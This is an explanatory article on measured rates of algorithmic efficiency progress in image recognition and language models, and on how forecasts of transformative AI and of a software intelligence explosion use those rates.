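| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

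These savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function, normalisation, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplied together, the separate savings should have made the modern version 3.55 times more efficient than the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times more efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a summary of what came before. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting the engine of a Model T in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how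 much engines have improved. The same caution applies to image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown divided their 44-fold saving into factors for separate ideas.

Some improvements were hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

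### A gain that grows with compute

If some improvements help large models more than small ones, that could explain the missing factor. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, in many sizes, on the same collection of web text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

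They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from each loss and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs, compute^(−0.089) for the Retro transformer and compute^(−0.093) for the modern one. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore made models improve much faster with scale, while changing four components of the transformer made little difference.

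These exponents determine how fast the gain grows with compute. To match a Retro transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The transformer's gain is the LSTM's compute divided by C, so it grows as C^0.33. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.1. The table applies the published fits to four compute budgets.

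| Compute used to train the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times as much |
| 10^18 | 60 times as much |
| 10^20 | 280 times as much |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 times as much |

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to represent a notable model's budget in 2023. They estimate a 1,309-fold gain at that budget, made up of a 352-fold gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied by a 3.7-fold gain from a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text. An influential 2020 paper had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study, named after a language model, found that they should increase parameters and training text equally. Getting this balance wrong wastes more compute as budgets grow, so the better rule also saves more at large scale.

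All the other improvements they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs, multiply the gain by another 2.6. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would provide.

The 3,360-fold total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier figure of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or a slight error in the exponents could explain the difference. The yearly rates are closer. A 3,360-fold gain over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1-fold a year, which means the compute needed halved about every 11 months.

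An older result, OpenAI's translation comparison, allows a rough check. A transformer matched Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based model, using about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 1/61 of Seq2Seq's compute. The fitted curves predict a saving of about 55-fold for a transformer with that much compute. The close match may be partly luck, since translation is a different task. But Seq2Seq used hundreds of times more compute than the LSTMs in the experiment, so the comparison gives some support to the first part of the extrapolation.

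### Progress against one baseline and none against another

When an improvement depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary series of mixture-of-experts transformers. The design never changes, but each year's model uses 4.1 times as much compute as the last, which matches the trend among notable models.

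| Year | Compute, relative to the first model | Gain over an LSTM, relative to the first model's gain | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.63 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 17 | 2.66 | 2-fold |
| 3 | 69 | 4.33 | 2-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The gain over an ordinary transformer with the same compute is always twofold, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both numbers are correct, but nobody in this example has invented anything since the first model, and a developer who already uses transformers would gain nothing from the 63% annual growth.

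A growth rate of 63% a year means a halving every 17 months, which happens to be close to OpenAI's 16 months for image recognition. But the language-model rate is a statistical estimate that pools models of all sizes. If later models gain more from their methods because they are larger, the equation may attribute an effect of scale to the passing of time. OpenAI's figure can't have arisen this way. Hernandez and Brown held the target fixed at AlexNet's accuracy, so training the same network for longer would not have counted as progress.

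*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on AI systems that help to improve AI, makes the same point with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little compute to benefit from it. The paper describes Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the usual assumption as conclusive, which seems too strong for results from such small models.

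### Small experiments, long extrapolations

The largest LSTM in these experiments had about 20 million parameters, and the whole final set of runs took three days on eight V100 chips. The estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in an exponent can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000.

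The results may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might improve an LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. The team did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and chose a single-layer LSTM because it beat a two-layer version at the smallest and largest sizes they tested. They also switched off dropout, which lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

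There is little independent evidence at larger scales, but it points in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and reports that some other advances gave little benefit, or even did harm, in small models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but the figure of 3,360 is much less certain.

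Scale doesn't explain all of the gains, either. Epoch AI's review notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better training data as the more likely reason. Its example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

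### What newer estimates measure

Several researchers have estimated progress since 2023, and their results range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread is because they measured different things.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of 38 tests of 179 models into a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes of model with the same data and algorithms, so the differences in capability between sizes come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. Among the leading models, better methods added about 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168),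 or about 6, each year.

Comparing models within one family avoids part of the problem that Whitfill described, because the methods stay the same, but the comparison covers only three families. The first two generations of Llama imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year, and the third implies 20-fold. With error margins, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

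*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has reached it. Scher used much the same approach as OpenAI used for AlexNet. For each of a dozen levels of test performance, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The median result was a 16-fold fall in compute a year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was close to 60-fold.

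Catching up can be easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one. The results also varied from about twofold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another. A critic commenting on Scher's full post said this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and attributed it to two models known for using compute inefficiently. Scher left them out and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted that removing two data points had still made a sizeable difference. Scher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

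*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures how much progress is shared among developers and how much is specific to particular companies. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first part of that period and the last. The midpoints of those parts are about 20 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

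Differences between developers were much larger than a year of shared progress. Microsoft's models needed about 61 times less compute than those of small developers to perform as well, which equals more than three years of progress at 3.5-fold a year. This lead may partly reflect uncounted compute, since Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data, which developers often generate with a larger model. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th.

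These differences matter less among the most capable models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the leading models' performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Better methods mattered far more among small models. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold with small developers included.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
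|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Known improvements, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests combined, leading models | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
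| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | About 7 months |

Epoch AI's reviewer guesses that, including training after the main run, the overall rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says his answer might change from day to day.

### From AlexNet's scale to the frontier

OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a very small scale by current standards. EfficientNet-b0 needed only about 10^16 FLOP to match AlexNet. At that scale, a decade of better methods in language modelling produced only about a 20-fold gain, so OpenAI's 44-fold saving in seven years is large for its scale. Leading image models now use far more compute, and DINOv3's main training run took about ten million times as much as EfficientNet-b0 did.

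Nobody has measured how the advantage over AlexNet changes across that range. At DINOv3's scale, the saving would still be 44-fold if the advantage did not grow, but roughly 10,000-fold if it grew as fast as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which increases 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

Some gains in image recognition clearly depend on model size, since Wightman and colleagues' short training recipe made small ResNets worse and large ones better. But the switch to transformers, which produced most of the scale-dependent gain in text, seems to have had no such effect on images. Smith and colleagues found that modern convolutional networks still matched transformers after very large training runs. Any large scale-dependent gain in image recognition would therefore have to come from changes that both kinds of network share, such as residual connections.

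Scale might also explain part of the gap between the two image-recognition estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu's data include many models far larger than AlexNet. If newer methods help those models more, the halving time estimated from this data (nine months) would be shorter than the one measured at AlexNet's accuracy (16 months). Their equation leaves this effect out, so it can't be used to test this explanation.

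## How forecasts use the image-recognition figures

To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, a forecaster needs to know how many operations developers will be able to buy and how much ability each operation will yield. Image recognition has a long record of gains in ability per operation, so several forecasters have applied its rate of improvement to AI in general. Hernandez and Brown did this in the study that produced the 16-month halving time.

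### Effective compute from 2012 to 2018

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. The estimate multiplies a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used in the largest training runs, found by an OpenAI survey, by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The efficiency figure comes from ShuffleNet v2, which by 2018 could match AlexNet with 25 times less compute.

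The two factors describe different systems. The factor of 25 comes from a small image classifier designed for phones, while the factor of 300,000 comes from the largest training runs of any kind, which by the end of the period included programs that played Go. Hernandez and Brown limit their claim to "capabilities of interest", meaning systems trained at close to the largest scale of 2018, such as AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and language models. This makes the 300,000 correct by definition, but they still have to assume that algorithms for Go, video games and text improved about as much as those for image classification.

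They thought 25 was probably too low, because they had found faster progress in translation and their method leaves out new capabilities. But they call this part of the study more speculative than the rest.

Epoch's nine-month halving time implies a 256-fold algorithmic gain over six years. Using that figure instead of 25 would raise the total growth from 7.5-million-fold to 77-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, though, the factor of 25 contributes only a fifth of the 7.5-million-fold growth, and physical compute contributes the rest. Even a tenfold error in the algorithmic factor would therefore leave most of the estimate intact on that scale. Such an error would matter more in forecasts where physical compute stops growing.

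Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether either trend would continue. They thought their results justified expecting slightly faster progress in the short term, and perhaps much faster progress in the long term if efficiency kept improving at a similar rate.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI went further in its Direct Approach model, which forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if people used it widely. Epoch AI describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, as the most similar earlier work. Cotra estimated how much compute such an AI would need by comparison with biology, including the human brain, while Epoch AI used a scaling law for language models.

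The model projects how much money developers will spend on their largest training run each year and how many FLOP a dollar will buy. Multiplying these gives physical compute, and multiplying again by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute. The model predicts that transformative AI will arrive in the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. Epoch AI ran this calculation many times, with random values for the uncertain inputs each time.

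To estimate algorithmic gains, Epoch AI starts with Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval equivalent to halving the compute needed every five to 15 months. It then multiplies this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", which is how much faster or slower algorithms for transformative AI improve than those for image recognition. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get values for the multiplier. In the published specification, the median is about 0.66, which lengthens the halving time from nine months to about 14. A cap on total improvement, also based on a poll, has a median of about 160,000-fold.

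The ImageNet data are therefore only a starting point, and a multiplier based on opinion sets how much of the rate carries over to the rest of AI. The multiplier's 80% range is about 0.36 to 1.24, which would turn a nine-month halving time into 25 months at the low end and about seven at the high end.

According to Epoch AI's log of changes, the starting point came from another staff poll until 31 July 2023, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI then replaced the poll with the image-recognition estimate and revised the interval that October. The appendix seems not to have been updated. It gives an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.156, which it describes as extrapolated from computer vision, but those values imply the same 80% interval as the old poll. A researcher who rebuilt the model from the appendix would get a typical halving time of about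 ten months instead of 14.

With its default settings, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI says these figures illustrate what extrapolating past trends would predict, not its researchers' overall view. One of the nine-month study's researchers warned against forecasting from a single figure. The model's wide interval and multiplier partly address that concern, but the multiplier is not based on data.

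### Why returns to research matter

Other forecasts concern whether AI systems could speed up AI research without any new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that they could in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* If AI systems did the research, more efficient algorithms would let a company run more of these systems on the same hardware. The additional systems would find further improvements, and the cycle would repeat.

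Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Hernandez and Brown quote a study that found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Whether automated research speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Returns to research, usually written r, measure this balance as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The critical value is 1, above which each doubling of effort supplies more than enough automated researchers for the next. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes algorithms four times as efficient, which supplies four times as many automated researchers. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.4 times as efficient, which supplies too few researchers for the next doubling.

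The usual model comes from the economics of growth:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × effort^λ × efficiency^(−β)

When λ is below 1, researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. When β is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two effects on the right must have cancelled out, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging this gives

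r = λ / β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The numerator of this fraction comes from the image-recognition studies. Because physical compute is fixed, hardware growth no longer makes an error in it small by comparison.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a formula for how quickly the pace of progress changes. Under the report's typical assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the next takes about 30% less time than the first. If r is 0.6, each takes 15% longer, and after ten the next takes four times as long as the first. The full model also lowers r as algorithms approach their maximum efficiency.

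### Two image-recognition rates in one estimate

Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought starts from an Epoch analysis of image recognition, which it considers the best-quality data on the question, and makes five adjustments.

| Step | Change | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's analysis of image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | × 2 | 2.8 |
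| Improvements made after the main training run count too | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | reduced by judgement | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 is Epoch's nine-month halving time divided by OpenAI's 16 months. Forethought reasons that as researchers get larger machines, they can keep finding easy improvements that work only at the new scale. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed accuracy, so its slower rate should not include these gains.

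This adjustment attributes the whole gap between the two studies to hardware scale, but chance, statistical method and the choice of networks could each explain part of it. Forethought also notes that OpenAI did not hold hardware fixed, because the compute needed to match AlexNet fell over time. Without the adjustment, r would be 3 before the last step. That step subtracts 30% (10% for each of three orders of magnitude of progress), which would leave 2.1 instead of 1.2.

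Forethought spreads its probability for r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a third of its central estimate to three times it. With a central estimate of 1.2, the chance that r is above 1 is 58%, which Forethought rounds to 60%. A central estimate of 2.1 would raise that chance to 84%.

### Papers, staff and money as measures of effort

The bottom of the fraction is harder to measure because nobody has a record of how many people worked on image recognition each year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, count published papers instead, as they say earlier work did. For image recognition, they count papers that OpenAlex, a public index of research, classifies under computer vision and deep learning. For language models, they count those classified under natural language processing and deep learning.

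Tadepalli's table of published estimates lists 1.26 for image recognition (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). A forecaster who relied on the image-recognition estimate would therefore see a real chance that automated research slows down, while one who relied on the language-model estimate would see little. But the ranges overlap so much that the true values could easily be the same.

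Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that it leaves out many of the people who train models, and that ideas cross between fields. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from work on images, so counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind them. The count of image papers probably also includes irrelevant work. A paper on finding tumours in scans may count as computer vision without helping anyone train an ImageNet classifier.

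Experiments also need compute, which could matter more than the choice between images and text. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on compute and one third on researchers. They calculate that if the number of automated researchers grew while experimental compute stayed the same, effective returns would be about a third of the estimates above. That gives 0.42 for image recognition and 0.63 for language models, both well below 1.

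Forethought makes a much smaller reduction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. It argues that the most important experiments are those as large as the leading models. The compute needed for each of these has grown along with the supply, so researchers have never been able to run many more of them, yet progress has continued. If Forethought had divided by three instead, its central estimate would have been about 0.5. Neither ImageNet nor a better count of papers can resolve this disagreement, because it is about how research works. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing their progress.

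Investment is another rough measure of effort. Hernandez and Brown report that investment in AI companies grew about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, and they think this probably helped sustain the pace of algorithmic progress. Efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy rose 25-fold over the same years. Since 25 is 5 × 5, efficiency doubled twice for each doubling of investment, which would make r about 2. Most of that money had nothing to do with ImageNet, so 2 isn't a serious estimate. But it comes from the slower of the two main image-recognition rates, which shows how much r depends on the measure of effort.

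### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI systems to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and to do them with less and less compute. If the systems couldn't do some essential task, the rest of the research would have to wait for humans to do it. If the systems didn't come to need less compute, a fixed number of chips would run the same number of automated researchers, who would have more and more tasks to cover.

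Each condition has its own return, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the growing share of tasks, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has increased. He estimates only 1.07 for efficiency, so he considers it the likely bottleneck. His efficiency calculation uses an average of four sources, one of which is the image-recognition rate.

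| Source | Growth in efficiency (natural-log points a year) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running openly available language models at a fixed score, with hardware improvements removed | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Language-model improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train ImageNet classifiers to a fixed accuracy | 0.92 | 1/6 |

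The weighted average is 0.92. Dividing it by 0.86, his figure for the yearly growth of research effort, gives 1.07.

The average equals the ImageNet rate, so removing ImageNet and keeping the other weights in proportion leaves the average unchanged. Replacing Epoch's nine-month halving time with OpenAI's 16 months lowers the ImageNet rate from 0.92 to 0.52, the average from 0.92 to 0.85, and the return from 1.07 to 0.99. Changing this one source, which has a sixth of the weight, therefore moves the central estimate across the critical value, though Tadepalli points out that a difference between 0.99 and 1.07 means nothing when the uncertainty is this large.

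Prices get the most weight because the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running a model, while the other three sources concern training. Hernandez and Brown's halving times for running image networks, 13 and 15 months, are closer to what Tadepalli needs, but they rest on few data points. Dividing the corresponding rates by 0.86 gives returns of about 0.74 and 0.64.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values for all the inputs to see how much the uncertainty matters. The return on efficiency was above 1 in 56% of the sets, and both returns were above 1 in 49%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An acceleration occurred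 in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

The 45% covers the combined rate, of which image recognition is only a small part. Tadepalli sets the width of the combined range by averaging the widths of the four sources' ranges, and ImageNet supplies about a fifth of the total. This method leaves out the disagreement between the sources, so his 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one of them, the 0.09 for improvements that don't depend on scale. But including the disagreement would barely change his result for efficiency. By a rough calculation, if each source is treated as a separate possibility and keeps the same weight, the return is still above 1 in about 57% of cases.

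### What different halving times imply

Tadepalli's figure for growth in research effort, 0.86 a year, makes it easy to test the image-recognition estimates on their own. A halving time of T months corresponds to growth of 12 × ln 2 / T a year, or about 8.3 / T. The table divides this by 0.86, and then by each end of his range, 0.64 to 1.15. The halving times of 4 and 25 months are the rounded ends of Epoch's 95% interval.

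| Halving time | Efficiency growth a year | Returns, if effort grows by 0.86 | Returns across his range for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.08 | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| 9 months (Epoch) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 to 1.4 |
| 16 months (OpenAI) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| 25 months | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The break-even halving time is 9.7 months. Epoch's central estimate is slightly shorter, and OpenAI's is much longer. Both estimates show that image-recognition algorithms improved quickly, but they suggest opposite answers about automated research.

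However, 0.86 is the wrong measure of effort for these rates. It is the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The image-recognition data start in 2012, and much of the work came from universities and from companies with no part in that hiring boom. If the number of people improving image classifiers grew more slowly than 0.86 a year, the true returns were higher than the table shows.

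The difference could be large. Tadepalli also mentions that research and engineering staff across the AI sector are growing by about 23% a year, or 0.21 natural-log points. Dividing annual efficiency growth, in the same units, by 0.21 gives returns of about 4.5 for a nine-month halving time, 2.5 for 16 months and 1.6 for 25 months, all above 1. Sector-wide staff are not image-recognition researchers either, so these figures are no more reliable than the ones in the table. A better estimate would count the people, or at least the papers, that contributed to training image classifiers over the years the efficiency data cover.

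### Why forecasters still use image recognition

ImageNet's main advantage is its long public record on an unchanged task. The prices that Tadepalli prefers cover only April 2024 to November 2025 and a few openly available models. He cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These falls also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. Alongside these prices, a decade of results on one dataset is a useful check, but it is not fully independent of the language-model training rate, because some of the same researchers estimated both in a similar way.

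The main objection to using image-recognition figures is that the forecasts are about automating AI research, which is a very different task. An automated researcher would have to plan experiments, write code and interpret results over days or weeks, while an ImageNet classifier chooses one of 1,000 labels for a photograph. Most of the networks are also tiny by current standards, which matters because some gains in language modelling depend heavily on scale. The data also leave out everything developers now do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools. To allow for this later work, Forethought shortens the training-efficiency doubling time from eight or nine months to six, without a measurement to support the change.

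Recent forecasts rely less on image recognition than earlier ones did. It supplied the whole algorithmic factor in OpenAI's 7.5-million-fold estimate and the starting rate in the Direct Approach. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper gives it one sixth of the weight and language models the other five sixths. Two other 2026 papers take their evidence about algorithms from language models. Mertens and colleagues measured progress only on a test of language models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* bases its argument about scale on experiments with small language models.
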